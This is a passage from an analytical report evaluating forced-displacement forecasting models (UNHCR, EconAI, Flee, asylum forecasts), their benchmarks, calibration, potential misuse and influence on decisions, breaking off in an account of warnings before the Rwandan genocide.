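Against that benchmark the model has a skill of 0.59 to 0.66, so it has clearly learned something. But it may have learned very little about surges. Suppose a forecaster gives every country the same 3 per cent chance of a surge, and otherwise knows perfectly which countries will have high flows and which will have low ones. The log loss would be

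−(0.03 ln 0.03 + 0.97 ln 0.97) ≈ 0.13

That is half the model's best result at this threshold, from a forecaster who has no idea where the next surge will be.

Last month's figure is a good but imperfect guide to whether a country's flow will be high or low. If 97 per cent of countries without a surge stay on the same side of the threshold from one month to the next, a forecaster who knew only that and the base rate of surges would have a log loss of about 0.27, almost the same as the model's 0.26. Henningsen does not report this share. The paper compares the model only with a forecaster who always picks the most common class, not with a no-change forecast.

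The scores improve at higher thresholds, and Henningsen concludes that larger movements produce stronger signals in the data. That may be true, but larger movements are also rarer, which by itself improves the log loss. If the classes at the threshold of 25,000 people were split 1, 9 and 90 per cent, always forecasting those frequencies would give a log loss of 0.36. The model's log loss of 0.19 one month ahead would then represent a skill of 0.47, lower than at the threshold of 2,000.

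At the highest threshold, the log loss also improves slightly with a longer lead time, falling from 0.19 at one month to 0.17 at six. A model that detected signs of an approaching crisis should do worse at longer lead times, so this one may rely mainly on conditions that hardly change in six months, or the difference may be due to chance.

Chance could easily have affected the results, because the tests cover only March to June 2024. At a base rate of 3 per cent, those four months would contain about 26 surges, some of them probably connected. No new war on the scale of Sudan's began in that period.

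Henningsen gives no precision or recall for surges, but reports that the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the model ranks cases, was consistently above 0.79. At 0.79, a country about to have a surge would on average rank below about 45 of the 212 countries without one.

A model can have high overall accuracy and still miss every surge, so precision and recall are needed too. An earlier draft, *Early Warning for Forced Displacement* (Henningsen and Del Panta, 2023), used yearly data and tested its model on 2021. Overall accuracy was 88 per cent for refugees and 82 per cent for internally displaced people, but the model missed all the sudden increases that year, seven in refugees and five in internal displacement. It put all seven countries with a sudden increase in refugees in the class for steady high flows. Its only four surge warnings, two for refugees and two for internally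 displaced people, were all wrong.

The draft was marked as work in progress, and the monthly model may do much better. But UNHCR's 2026 paper on Africa also reports that model's accuracy, which it puts at over 80 per cent in predicting sudden increases. This figure is unhelpful because surges are so rare that someone who never predicted one would be right about 97 per cent of the time.

### Overconfidence about surges

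For forecasts one month ahead at the lowest threshold, the model's expected calibration error for surges was 10 percentage points, which is large for an event with a base rate of 3 per cent. Henningsen nevertheless describes the model's overall calibration as strong.

If 3 per cent of the test cases were surges, forecasts that were too low can explain at most 3 points of the 10-point average gap, because a forecast can't go below zero. Forecasts that were too high must explain at least 7 points. The average forecast was therefore roughly between 7 and 13 per cent, which would mean 15 to 28 surges a month across 219 countries, while the actual number would be six or seven.

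The largest gap in any group of forecasts was 27 percentage points at the lowest threshold and 61 percentage points at the threshold of 5,000 people. Henningsen found that the model was especially overconfident when it put the chance of a surge at 30 to 50 per cent, and warned that agencies could misdirect resources if they took such figures at face value.

Part of the problem may come from how the model produces its probabilities. It first uses Platt scaling, which fits a curve that turns each raw score into a probability:

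p = 1 / (1 + exp(a × score + b))

The modeller chooses a and b so that the probabilities match how often the event happened. A second step then shifts the results so that the best cut-off for issuing a warning, t, becomes 50 per cent:

p′ = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(t) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the best cut-off were 10 per cent, a country with a 10 per cent chance of a surge would have a score of 50 per cent, and one with a 20 per cent chance would have a score of 67 per cent. The rescaling makes it easy to sort countries into classes, but the scores are no longer the chance of a surge. Combining the three comparisons may reduce this distortion without removing it.

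Henningsen also used the test data to guide the Platt scaling, so calibration could be worse in new months. An agency could still use the model to rank countries, but it should not compare these percentages directly with its cost-loss ratio.

### Has UNHCR used it?

The public record of Henningsen's paper lists only one version, from April 2025. UNHCR does not appear to have published a comparison of the model's later forecasts with what happened. Even a monthly list of the ten countries at highest risk, published in advance, would be more informative than the four-month test.

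Even with the model, UNHCR still does not have the warning system it wants. UNHCR's *Global early warning system on forced displacement* says that field operations, regional bureaus and headquarters jointly identify high-risk countries, but that the agency lacks a systematic, data-driven system with real-time alerts. Working with the VIEWS consortium, the project reviewed more than 100 existing systems and shortlisted 14 as possible partners. In November 2024, UNHCR announced that it would develop a global system with the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology (UNHCR, 2024).

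Henningsen recommends using the model alongside local expertise to support decisions, and advises against letting it trigger aid automatically. This advice is sensible given the calibration results.

### The price of catching more surges

EconAI, a research team that includes Mueller and Rauh of ConflictForecast, has been more open about its misses. It presented its model at the UNHCR workshop. In its definition, a crisis begins when more than 500 people per million inhabitants flee a country in a year, after a year below that level. Among 190 countries, 52 crises began between 2019 and 2023. The table adds up the results for those five years:

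| Risk score needed for a warning | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 7 | 45 | 1 | 88% | 13% |
| 0.02 | 39 | 13 | 167 | 19% | 75% |

At the strict setting, almost every warning was right, but the model missed most crises. At the loose setting, it predicted three-quarters of the crises, but four out of five warnings were wrong. By the cost-loss rule, the loose setting is worth using only if preparing costs less than about 19 per cent of the loss it would avoid. Some cheap measures, such as updating a contingency plan, could meet that condition, but moving hundreds of staff probably would not.

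The model worked best where there had already been violence or people had begun to leave, but it also gave most of its false alarms there. EconAI found crises without either sign much harder to forecast, though news topics raised the estimated risk for some of them. The results don't cover countries that were already above the threshold, even if the number of people fleeing them then grew quickly.

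A second EconAI model forecasts the yearly flow between each pair of countries. For flows of 1,001 to 10,000 people, its average error was 37 per cent lower than that of a no-change forecast, but for larger flows it was only 6 per cent lower. Ranges meant to contain 99 per cent of outcomes contained just 44 per cent of the flows above 10,000. That comparison makes the model look somewhat worse than it is, because picking out the largest flows afterwards also picks out many of the surprises. But the team says the model "is not a spike model".

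In *Forecasting Forced Displacement Flows Using Machine Learning with Text Data*, a later paper on the method, Talvi Robledo, Rauh and colleagues (2026) attribute some of the difficulty to sparse yearly data and reporting delays. Yearly data give only one outcome per country each year, instead of the twelve that monthly data would give, and cannot show whether people began fleeing in January or November.

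### A model for smaller areas

UNHCR has since built CLIFDEW-GRID, a monthly model that forecasts refugee flight from cells about 55 kilometres wide in 25 African countries. It sorts each cell into one of three groups by the number of people leaving in a month: up to 10, 11 to 500, or more than 500. Fewer than 0.3 per cent of cases are in the top group.

The modellers combined gradient-boosted trees with neural networks that detect patterns across neighbouring cells and over time. They tested this ensemble on data from 2024 and 2025 and compared it with a no-change forecast. In the table, the precision-recall area covers flights of more than 500 people, while the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), covers all three groups together. Higher scores are better for both.

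| Lead time | Precision-recall area, no change | Precision-recall area, ensemble | F1, no change | F1, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.989 | 0.988 |
| 3 months | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.756 | 0.757 |
| 6 months | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.653 | 0.667 |

The ensemble is far better than a no-change forecast by precision-recall area, but there is almost no difference by F1 score. Precision-recall area measures how well a model ranks cells by risk, which a no-change forecast can't do because it puts every cell in one of three groups. The F1 score depends only on which group each cell is put in. The ensemble is therefore useful for deciding which cells to check first, but it may be little better than last month's figures at predicting which group a cell will be in. A separate F1 score for large flights would help settle this, but UNHCR does not give one.

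The model identified just over 53 per cent of the large flights up to six months ahead. For every 100 large flights, it missed about 47 and raised fewer false alarms than that, so more than half of its warnings must have been right. This is an impressive result for such a rare event, if the model performs as well in use.

But a large flight in this test is not necessarily a surge. If 600 people leave the same cell every month for a year, the model gets credit for predicting 12 large flights, and a no-change forecast would predict 11 of them. UNHCR's example is a forecast made in August 2024 for February 2025. The map highlighted Darfur, Burkina Faso, parts of eastern Congo and the Lake Chad basin, and closely matched the recorded flight. All of these were already well-known crises in August 2024. Scoring only the first month in which a cell passed 500 people would show how well the model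 predicts new flights.

The test may also overstate the model's accuracy. UNHCR's full report says that the modellers used the test data to decide how much weight to give each part of the ensemble, while the technical paper says they used separate validation data. If the full report is right, the model was partly tuned on the data used to test it.

This model covers only refugees and asylum seekers registered by UNHCR. Between 2009 and 2024, UNHCR registered 10.4 million from the 25 countries, while IDMC recorded 89.1 million internal displacements caused by conflict there, so the data leave out most flight. Only a third of the registration records show where in a district someone came from, so UNHCR has to estimate the cell for many of the others.

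UNHCR acknowledges that its models don't predict mass flight well, and suggests adding expert judgement and scenarios, which describe what could happen without predicting when. The largest cases of the past decade show why that might help.

### The Rohingya, 2017

Close to a million people fled their homes in Myanmar in 2017. Most were Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Rakhine state, escaping an army campaign. Nair and colleagues later concluded that Foresight would have missed the crisis.

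Missing data would have been part of the reason. Foresight had poor data on Myanmar and used national averages, in which the persecution of one minority in one state barely shows. Its training data also began in 1995, so it left out the flights of hundreds of thousands of Rohingya to Bangladesh in 1978 and 1991–92.

The immediate cause of the flight was the army leaders' decision on how to respond to attacks by Rohingya militants. No economic indicator could have revealed the date or scale of the army's operation. But the Rohingya's history, and the army's earlier campaigns against them, would have justified putting them near the top of any list of groups at risk. Such a list could have supported preparations in Bangladesh even if nobody knew the month in which people would flee. Nair and colleagues write that the humanitarian community "largely missed warning signs" before the crises in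 Myanmar and Syria.

### Sudan, 2023

The Danish Refugee Council forecast that the number of displaced people would rise by 1.9 million across 26 countries in 2023. Weeks later, in April, war broke out between Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group. By the end of 2024, Sudan alone had 11.6 million internally displaced people.

Lack of data on Sudan is a weaker explanation here. The country had a long record of war and displacement, and the rivalry between the two forces was public knowledge. But much of the earlier fighting had been in Darfur and the south, while this war began in the capital, Khartoum. A model trained mainly on the locations of past deaths would have been unlikely to predict mass flight from the city.

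The timing of the fighting depended largely on two commanders and the people around them, who may not have known six months earlier that they would fight. That limits what any model could have predicted in October 2022. By early April 2023 there was more evidence, including a public dispute over how to merge the two forces, so a forecast made days or weeks ahead had a better chance of being right.

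UNHCR could test how much its two models would have helped before the war in Sudan. The data for both go back to before the war, but their published tests begin in 2024, when Sudan was already one of the world's largest displacement crises. A much harder test would be to train them on data up to the end of 2022 and use them to forecast April to September 2023. This would show whether Sudan's forecast risk rose before the war and how many other countries had the same level of risk, which determines the number of false alarms.

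### The Middle East, 2026

The Danish Refugee Council published its annual forecast in April 2026, in the seventh week of the war that began in the Middle East on 28 February. By then one in five people in Lebanon had fled their homes, according to the council's secretary general, quoted in Myanmar Now's *Forced displacements to soar by 4.2 million worldwide by 2027*.

The forecast covered neither the war nor Iran and Lebanon, so the miss was a gap in coverage more than a failed prediction. Foresight depends largely on yearly indicators, and its data ended eight weeks before the war began. UNHCR's global model would have had a different problem. It counts only people who cross a border, and most of the roughly 4 million people displaced in Iran and Lebanon stayed in their own countries. Even a perfect forecast of refugee numbers would therefore have given little idea of the need.

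As in Myanmar and Sudan, a few leaders decided when the violence would start, and governments planning an attack have good reason to hide the date. But Iran and Lebanon had both seen mass flight recently. Iran had around ten million movements during twelve days of war in June 2025, and at least 900,000 people were displaced inside Lebanon at the start of 2025. A simple rule, such as covering every country where more than half a million people had fled in the past two years, would have put both countries on the council's list before the war began.

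## Forecasting where displaced people will go

Aid agencies need to know where displaced people will go so that they can decide where to send tents. Most displaced people do not go far. In Syria and Yemen, most of those who stayed in the country remained in their home province, and in Somalia the most common moves between regions were to a neighbouring one. To make more precise predictions, forecasters have fitted statistical models to past movements and simulated the journeys of individual people. In Europe, they forecast how many people will apply for asylum. Most of the published tests used information that nobody would have had at the time, so their scores are weaker evidence of real forecasting accuracy than they appear.

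### Flows between provinces and regions

The traditional statistical tool is the gravity model, which Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz describe in their review of displacement forecasting. It assumes that more people move between places that are large and close together:

flow from i to j = k × (size of i)^a × (size of j)^b / (distance)^c

The modeller estimates k, a, b and c from past flows. If c is 1, doubling the distance halves the flow. The method needs records of where people came from and where they went, which are often harder to get than a count of arrivals.

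Huynh and Basu (2018), in *Forecasting Internally Displaced Population Migration Patterns in Syria and Yemen*, had such records for Syria in 2016–2017 and Yemen in 2014–2017. They forecast how many people would move between each pair of provinces in the next month. Their inputs were the previous month's flow, the distance, the number of violent events in both provinces, and food and fuel prices. They used prices from three months earlier because recent ones would not have been available in time. A random forest did slightly better than the other five models they tried.

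Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz forecast monthly arrivals in each of Somalia's 18 regions for Project Jetson, an experiment by UNHCR's innovation team. They forecast one to three months ahead because field staff needed about that long to prepare. They trained their models on data up to the end of 2018 and tested them on data from January 2019 to August 2020.

The table compares the best model in each test with two simple forecasts. The figures are root mean squared errors, in people, so lower is better. They cannot be compared between countries, because the Somali models forecast all arrivals in a region and the others forecast flows between pairs of provinces.

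| Test | Best model | No change | Average of past months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria, 1 month ahead | 9,577 | 10,661 | 10,587 |
| Yemen, 1 month ahead | 1,140 | 1,413 | 1,332 |
| Somalia, 1 month ahead | 6,288 | 8,594 | 6,437 |
| Somalia, 3 months ahead | 6,669 | not given | 6,512 |

The choice of benchmark mattered most in Somalia. One month ahead, the best model's error was 27 per cent lower than a no-change forecast's, but only 2 per cent lower than the error from using the average of all past months. Three months ahead, the average was slightly better than any of the models. Even the 2 per cent overstates the best model's advantage, because that model, a small neural network, stood out only on the test data. Five of the other seven machine-learning models had fitted the training data better. One of them, a larger neural network, had an error of 1,377 in training and 6,555 in the test,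 which means it had largely memorised the training data.

Huynh and Basu's gains hold up better. Measured in people, their random forest's error was 10 per cent lower than that of the better simple forecast in Syria and 14 per cent lower in Yemen. They emphasise larger gains of 26 and 17 per cent over a no-change forecast, but measured these on the logarithm of the flow. On that scale, forecasting 100 people when 10 come counts as the same error as forecasting 10,000 when 1,000 come, so the many small flows largely determine the score. An agency with a fixed number of tents should care more about the gain measured in people.

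The Somali team also considered using logarithms but decided against it because field staff had told them that accuracy mattered most in the regions with the most arrivals. Banadir, which contains Mogadishu, received an average of 10,552 people a month, while Nugaal received 474. The team had experimented with a separate model for each region, but 116 months of data were too few to train 18 models reliably, so they trained one model on all the regions together. The resulting models tended to do well in regions with many arrivals and worse than simple averages in regions with few.

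Both teams dropped cases with no recorded movement because they could not tell whether nobody had moved or the movement had gone uncounted. This was reasonable, but it made the Syrian test easier than the real task. Syria has 14 provinces, which gives 196 possible pairs, including moves within a province, and 4,704 combinations of pair and month over two years. Huynh and Basu had data for 1,505 of them. Their test therefore measures how well the model estimates the size of a flow that occurred, but an agency would also need to know which other routes people were about to start using.

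None of these models was good at predicting sudden spikes. Huynh and Basu's random forest was right 70 per cent of the time in Syria and 74 per cent in Yemen when predicting whether a flow would rise, compared with 63 and 67 per cent for the historical average. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz argue that machine learning is still worth pursuing because an average of past arrivals can never predict anything unusual. That is true, but their own models also mostly underestimated the spikes. They described the Somali models as work in progress, not ready for use.

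### Simulating journeys

Flee, an agent-based model developed mainly at Brunel University London, represents displaced people as individual "agents" and moves them around a map by fixed rules. The map consists of conflict zones, towns and camps, joined by roads of known length.

Suleimenova, Bell and Groen (2017), in *A generalized simulation development approach for predicting refugee destinations*, tested it on refugees from Burundi, the Central African Republic and Mali. For each simulated day, the program creates as many agents as UNHCR's refugee count rose by on that day and puts them in conflict zones, with more in the larger towns. An agent in a conflict zone always leaves. In any other town it has a 30 per cent chance of moving on each day, and in a camp only a 0.1 per cent chance. It then chooses a road at random, and each road's chance is proportional to

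attractiveness of the next place / length of the road

Places abroad have an attractiveness of 2, ordinary towns in the home country 1, and conflict zones 0.25. Suppose an agent is in a town with roads to a camp abroad 100 kilometres away, a quiet town 50 kilometres away and a conflict zone 25 kilometres away. Dividing each destination's attractiveness by its distance gives the roads weights of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01, so the agent has a 40 per cent chance of heading for the camp, 40 per cent for the quiet town and 20 per cent for the conflict zone. It can travel up to 200 kilometres a day.

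Suleimenova and colleagues chose these numbers by intuition and did not adjust them to fit the refugee data. This makes the test more convincing, because a modeller who tunes enough rules can reproduce almost any past crisis. When they later varied the numbers, most of the changes made little difference. The main exception was the chance of leaving an ordinary town; raising it reduced the error.

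They measured error by the averaged relative difference:

ARD = sum over all camps of |simulated refugees − actual refugees| / total actual refugees

Suppose 600 refugees are in camp A and 400 in camp B, but the simulation puts 800 in A and 200 in B. It is off by 200 at each camp, so the ARD is 400/1,000, or 0.4. The simulation put only 200 people in the wrong camp, but the ARD counts each of them twice, once as missing from B and once as extra in A. When the simulated total matches the real one, half the ARD is the share of refugees in the wrong place.

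Ghorbani, Suleimenova and colleagues (2024), in *Flee 3*, tested a newer version on ten conflicts. These are the results for the rules they recommend:

| Conflict | ARD | Refugees in the wrong place |
|---|---|---|
| Mali 2017 | 0.22 | 11% |
| Nigeria 2016 | 0.26 | 13% |
| Mali 2012 | 0.33 | 17% |
| Syria 2013 | 0.34 | 17% |
| Tigray 2020 | 0.38 | 19% |
| Central African Republic 2013 | 0.39 | 20% |
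| Nigeria 2022 | 0.47 | 24% |
| Burundi 2015 | 0.49 | 25% |
| South Sudan 2016 | 0.50 | 25% |
| South Sudan 2013 | 0.54 | 27% |

On average, the simulation put about one refugee in five in the wrong place. Another set of rules, with faster travel, did slightly better, but Ghorbani and colleagues consider it less realistic. Letting simulated refugees consider more distant places when planning their routes increased the average error.

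An agency that used the spread between repeated runs of the simulation as its margin of error would be far too confident. When Ghorbani and colleagues ran each test 25 times, the best and worst ARD differed by less than 0.01 in almost every case. The chance decisions of many thousands of agents average out, but every run uses the same map and rules, so the errors are nearly the same each time.

A model can forecast where displaced people will go without simulating individuals. *Markov Chain Models of Refugee Migration Data* (2019) presents one that uses only the probability of moving from each place to the next. With the same rules, this approach and a simulation of individuals should give similar averages if the simulated people are identical and rarely affect one another. Simulating individuals becomes useful when camps fill up or when some groups behave differently from others.

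In *Walking through complex spatial patterns of climate and conflict-induced displacements*, Carranza, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used random walks of this kind to estimate the routes people took in Somalia. They used 20,220 displacement records from February to June 2025, which list origins and destinations but not routes. Their simulated travellers encountered mainly drought and conflict on the way. However, each link in their network is a completed journey, not a stretch of road. Joining links therefore assumes that people who arrive in a town will move on in the same way as those who fled from it, and Carranza and colleagues had no records of actual routes to check this against.

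### What the simulations were given

Flee's tests on past conflicts measured whether its movement rules are reasonable when everything else is known, so they were not forecasts. The modellers gave Flee the total number of refugees from UNHCR's records and the places and dates of battles from ACLED's. They also entered border closures and the opening of new camps on the dates when they happened. In the Central African Republic, for example, Flee reproduced a seven-month pause in arrivals at camps in the Democratic Republic of the Congo because the modellers had closed the border in the simulation for those months.

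The program also received information about the result it was meant to forecast. It needs a capacity for each camp because agents avoid full ones. In earlier tests, according to Ghorbani and colleagues, the developers set each camp's capacity to the highest number of refugees recorded there in the data used for checking. A simulation that sends too many people to a small camp will then stop at about the right number. For the ten-conflict test, the developers raised the capacities to 125 per cent of that number, which increased the ARD by 0.05 on average. This is more realistic, but the capacities still indicate roughly how large each camp will become.

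The 2017 test compared Flee with six simple forecasts, only two of which, like Flee, used the true total number of refugees. One of these two assumed that each camp's share of the total would stay as it was on day 7, and the other used the shares on day 30. Flee's error was about half as large as theirs in Mali and 55 to 66 per cent lower in the Central African Republic. In Burundi it was 21 per cent lower than with the day-30 shares but only 6 per cent lower than with the day-7 shares.

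These are respectable gains, but the benchmark was weak. The simulation of the Central African Republic ran for 820 days, and nobody managing camps there would have kept relying on shares from the first month. A fairer benchmark would update the shares whenever UNHCR published a new count, and that might be much harder for Flee to beat. Flee would still have an advantage in the first days of a crisis, when there are no shares to use yet.

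### Forecasting the fighting as well

Forecasting with Flee requires users to specify future battles. In *An agent-based forced displacement simulation*, Suleimenova, Low and Groen worked with the aid organisation Save the Children to make forecasts for the war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia. They first simulated the period from November 2020 to 29 March 2021, with an ARD of 0.45. They then forecast arrivals in Sudan over the next 100 days under 18 scenarios, each with 5, 10 or 15 major outbreaks of fighting at random places within selected districts.

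They also had to guess how many people each outbreak would displace. They assumed 10,000 for every day of fighting in any settlement, because that figure had worked well for the first month of the war. The simulation showed arrivals rising sharply at two camps, Hamdayet and Um Rakuba. The study appeared in 2022, long after the 100 days had passed, but it does not compare the forecast with the actual arrivals. Flee's developers have published few real forecasts made with it, so that comparison would have been more useful than another test on a past war.

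Xue, Schincariol and colleagues (2025), in *Using machine learning to forecast conflict events for use in forced migration*, replaced the invented battles with predicted ones. They trained a random forest on the five years before each of four past conflicts and used it to predict which places would have fighting on each day of the simulation. In another version, they predicted only when fighting would first reach each place and assumed that it would then continue. UNHCR's records still supplied the refugee numbers. The table gives the ARD for the more realistic of their two sets of movement rules:

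| Conflict | Recorded fighting | Predicted fighting, daily | Predicted first fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali 2012 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Burundi 2015 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| South Sudan 2013 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Central African Republic 2013 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

In three of the four conflicts, Flee was more accurate with predicted battles than with real ones. This is not encouraging, because the predictions were mostly poor. In South Sudan, the random forest identified only about 5 per cent of the cases of fighting. It ranked cases little better than chance in both South Sudan and Mali, yet in Mali the simulation's error was half as large with the predicted battles as with the real ones.

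Xue and colleagues found no clear relation between the accuracy of the conflict forecast and that of the simulation. They suggest that ACLED may have missed important battles, that their way of entering battles into the simulation may be too crude, or that UNHCR's counts may be wrong. A simpler possible explanation is that Flee gets most of its accuracy from the map, the camps and the known number of refugees, and very little from the location of the fighting. In Mali, two camps held about three-quarters of the refugees, so a simulation that fills those two at roughly the right rate will score well wherever the battles are.

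This would be easy to check by running Flee with battles placed at random. If the error stayed the same, agencies could ignore conflict forecasts when choosing between camps, but they would also have little reason to prefer Flee to a table of distances and camp sizes. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz note that, in agent-based models generally, different theories of behaviour can produce similar predictions. A good match with past data therefore doesn't show that a model's rules are right.

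Flee's developers acknowledge that it cannot yet forecast accurately how many people a future conflict will displace. Until it can, its most defensible use is to estimate how an assumed total would divide among destinations, such as how many people would reach each camp if 50,000 crossed the border. That could help an agency plan even if nobody knows whether the true number will be 20,000 or 100,000. Suleimenova, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-enhanced agent-based modelling approach for forced displacement predictions*, propose updating the simulation with information from satellite images, news and social media, but they have not yet tested the idea.

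### Asylum applications in Europe

European governments have better records than most countries bordering a war, because people who seek asylum in Europe usually have to apply for it. Forecasters can therefore use weekly or monthly counts of applications by nationality. These counts can differ from the number of arrivals, because people may apply weeks after they enter, and a backlog at a registration office can look like a fall in demand for asylum.

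Marcello Carammia, Stefano Iacus and Teddy Wilkin published a system in 2022 that forecasts asylum applications up to four weeks ahead. It models the flow from each country of origin to each destination country separately and refits the models as new data arrive, so that a predictor can count for less if it stops being useful. The inputs include news events and internet searches in the country of origin, detections of irregular crossings at the EU's borders, and the share of applicants whom the destination country accepts. Border detections make the task easier than forecasting how many people will flee, because many future applicants have already reached Europe. Four weeks is enough time to move caseworkers or open spare beds, but probably not to build a reception centre.

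Konstantin Boss and co-authors forecast further ahead, predicting monthly asylum applications in the EU by people from 157 countries. Their combination of random forests and gradient-boosted trees beat a no-change forecast at horizons of 3 to 12 months. For the largest flows, it did so even with Google searches as the only input, which is useful because search data are available almost immediately. Beating a no-change forecast months ahead is more demanding than beating it days or weeks ahead, but a comparison with an average of past months would also have been useful, given what happened in Somalia.

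Forecasts of asylum applications can miss a very large movement. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, the EU gave Ukrainians temporary protection without requiring them to apply for asylum, so millions of people barely appeared in the application figures. *An agent-based framework to study forced migration* (Mehrab and colleagues, 2024) instead simulates how many people would leave Ukraine in the first phase of the war. The model forecasts the daily number of refugees but not their destinations (Xue and colleagues), and a border town in Poland would have needed both.

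The EU-funded research project ITFLOWS built EUMigraTool to cover the whole journey. According to Ghorbani and colleagues, the tool combines Flee's simulations of movement near the conflict with models of migration to Europe and of tension between communities inside the EU, and presents the results to aid organisations on a dashboard. Flee's error for refugee camps doesn't measure how accurate the combined tool is for arrivals in Europe. Errors in the early stages carry over into the later ones, so the combined tool needs its own test against a no-change forecast.

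### Reception or border control

A government that expects 20,000 people at a crossing can use the forecast to send doctors and buses, or to send soldiers to close the road. An EU regulation adopted in 2024 requires the European Commission to project arrivals for the coming year, including arrivals by sea, as part of deciding which member states will get help from the others. This is meant to share responsibility for reception, but politicians who want fewer people to arrive can use the same figures.

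Simulations raise a more specific concern because they can show the effect of closing a border before anyone does it. HiDALGO's *simulation development approach (SDA)*, a project page about the method behind Flee, lists this among the method's uses and says that the evidence could reduce unintended consequences. An aid agency could use a simulation to see which camps would fill up if a neighbouring country shut its crossings, but a government could use it to decide which crossings to shut. This danger is plausible, but neither HiDALGO nor Ghorbani and colleagues, who report that Save the Children in Nigeria and ITFLOWS have used Flee, describe a case in which a state closed a border because of a Flee forecast.

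The cost-loss rule helps explain why even accurate forecasts can lead to harm. For an aid agency, the loss is the suffering of people who arrive and find no shelter. A border ministry may count the arrivals themselves as the loss and ignore what happens to people who are turned back. It could then follow a well-calibrated forecast perfectly and still do great harm. After a false alarm, an agency that prepared for people who never came has wasted some money, but a government that closed a border may have trapped the smaller number who needed to cross.

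Ghorbani and colleagues discuss the misuse of forecasts by malicious parties and offer several safeguards. Flee's code is public, so aid organisations with little money can use it and outsiders can inspect it. The program needs no personal data because it draws each agent's characteristics from population statistics. The developers leave precise forecasts of the total number of displaced people outside Flee's main scope, partly for ethical reasons, although the newest version includes a simple way to estimate that total.

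These measures protect individuals better than they protect groups. Flee 3 can break down its forecasts by age, gender, religion and ethnicity, and it can record how many people from each group are on each road on each day. Such a record could help an agency decide where to put water points or staff who speak the right language. An armed group could also use it to find people of a particular ethnicity without knowing their names. Making the code public doesn't prevent this, because anyone can run it.

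Ghorbani and colleagues also could not check whether the simulation sends the right groups to the right places, because they had no UNHCR data broken down by these characteristics. An agency can reduce the risk by publishing only district totals and restricting access to forecasts for roads and ethnic groups. It would lose little, since nobody yet knows whether the detailed forecasts are accurate.

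## Whether warnings have changed decisions

Border ministries and aid agencies may leave many forecasts unused. There are well-documented cases in which officials received a warning of mass violence or hunger and did little, and a few in which aid came sooner after a warning. There is hardly any public evidence on whether statistical forecasts of conflict have changed decisions.

### Why influence is hard to prove

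It is hard to tell whether a warning changed a decision, because nobody can observe what a government or agency would have done without it. Suppose UNHCR receives a forecast in March and moves tents to a border in April. It may have moved them because of the forecast, because its local staff phoned, or because the tents were left over from another emergency nearby.

A warning that leads to successful prevention also looks wrong afterwards. Suppose mediators receive 100 warnings of war, 40 of which would come true if nobody acted. They act on 50 of the warnings, chosen at random, and prevent half of the wars in that group. War then follows 10 of the warnings they acted on and 20 of the others. Precision falls from 40 to 30 per cent, although the forecasts are no worse. A model trained on these results would underestimate the danger in countries where nobody intervenes.

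Such self-defeating forecasts are mainly a problem for those trying to prevent a war. Putting up tents at a border doesn't stop the fighting, so an agency can act on a forecast of arrivals and still check later whether it was right. Forecasts of hunger or disease are harder to check because aid is meant to reduce both. A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts, for example if people leave a city because they have heard that an attack is coming.

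Dated documents can partly solve this problem by showing who received a warning and what that person did next. Official inquiries often have access to such documents, but governments usually order inquiries after a disaster and do not hold them when a war fails to break out. The public record therefore contains more ignored warnings than heeded ones, whatever the true proportion.

### What VIEWS knows about its users

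The VIEWS team, which runs the conflict forecasts described earlier, has said openly how little it knows about their effects. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026) is its report for 2025 to the Complex Risk Analytics Fund, which gave $700,000 to extend the forecasts to the number of people who will need aid. The fund asked PRIO to rate the project's results from 1 to 5 and to justify each rating:

| Result | PRIO's rating | Justification |
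|---|---|---|
| Informed decisions on funding or resources | 3 | Several organisations consult the forecasts, but their exact role is unknown |
| Strengthened partners' early warning and early action | 5 | VIEWS is the leading public system and is free to use |
| Led to earlier, faster or better-targeted aid | 3 | PRIO cannot find out what organisations decide |

PRIO knows that the British, German and Canadian governments use the forecasts, partly for internal planning. But it writes that, because of political sensitivities, "we are rarely made privy to how the forecasts are used".

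The top rating is therefore for making forecasts available, not for strengthening anyone's early action. The two middle ratings are no better supported, because a team that cannot find out what its users decide cannot justify choosing 3 over 1 or 5.

The fund also asked for at least three examples of concrete decisions with measurable outcomes. PRIO gave four, but none describes aid that arrived earlier or money that went somewhere else because of a forecast. One is a food-crisis fund that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) has planned but not launched. The fund's rules for releasing money would include VIEWS forecasts. Another is a Canadian forecasting contest for which VIEWS supplied data. The other two are a funding proposal with the World Food Programme and talks with OCHA about automatic alerts.

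Users downloaded VIEWS data from OCHA's data exchange more than 5,500 times in 2025. This shows interest, but a sample answer on the fund's own form includes the lesson that downloads do not show how data informed decisions.

The forecasts may still influence decisions without any public sign of it, since a foreign ministry has good reason not to announce that a model rates a friendly government as likely to face a war. Only the users can supply better evidence. A ministry could write down its plans before seeing each month's forecast, note any changes to them afterwards, and publish the record a few years later.

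### Rwanda, 1994

Rwanda is the most studied case of a warning that officials did not act on. Hutu extremists organised the killing of about 800,000 people, most of them Tutsi, in about 100 days from April 1994. The United Nations commissioned an independent inquiry, which had access to UN files and staff and reported in 1999.

Waly Bacre Ndiaye, a UN human rights investigator, visited Rwanda in April 1993 and found that attackers were singling out Tutsi because of their ethnicity. His report, published eight months before the genocide, discussed whether the word genocide might apply and recommended steps to prevent more massacres. According to the inquiry, the key people in the UN seem largely to have ignored it.

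The best-known warning is a cable of 11 January 1994 from Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda. An informant who trained the Interahamwe militia had told the mission that he had been ordered to register all Tutsi in the capital, Kigali, and suspected the purpose was to exterminate them. He said his men could kill up to 1,000 people in 20 minutes. He also described a plan to kill Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw its troops, and offered to reveal a store of at least 135 weapons.

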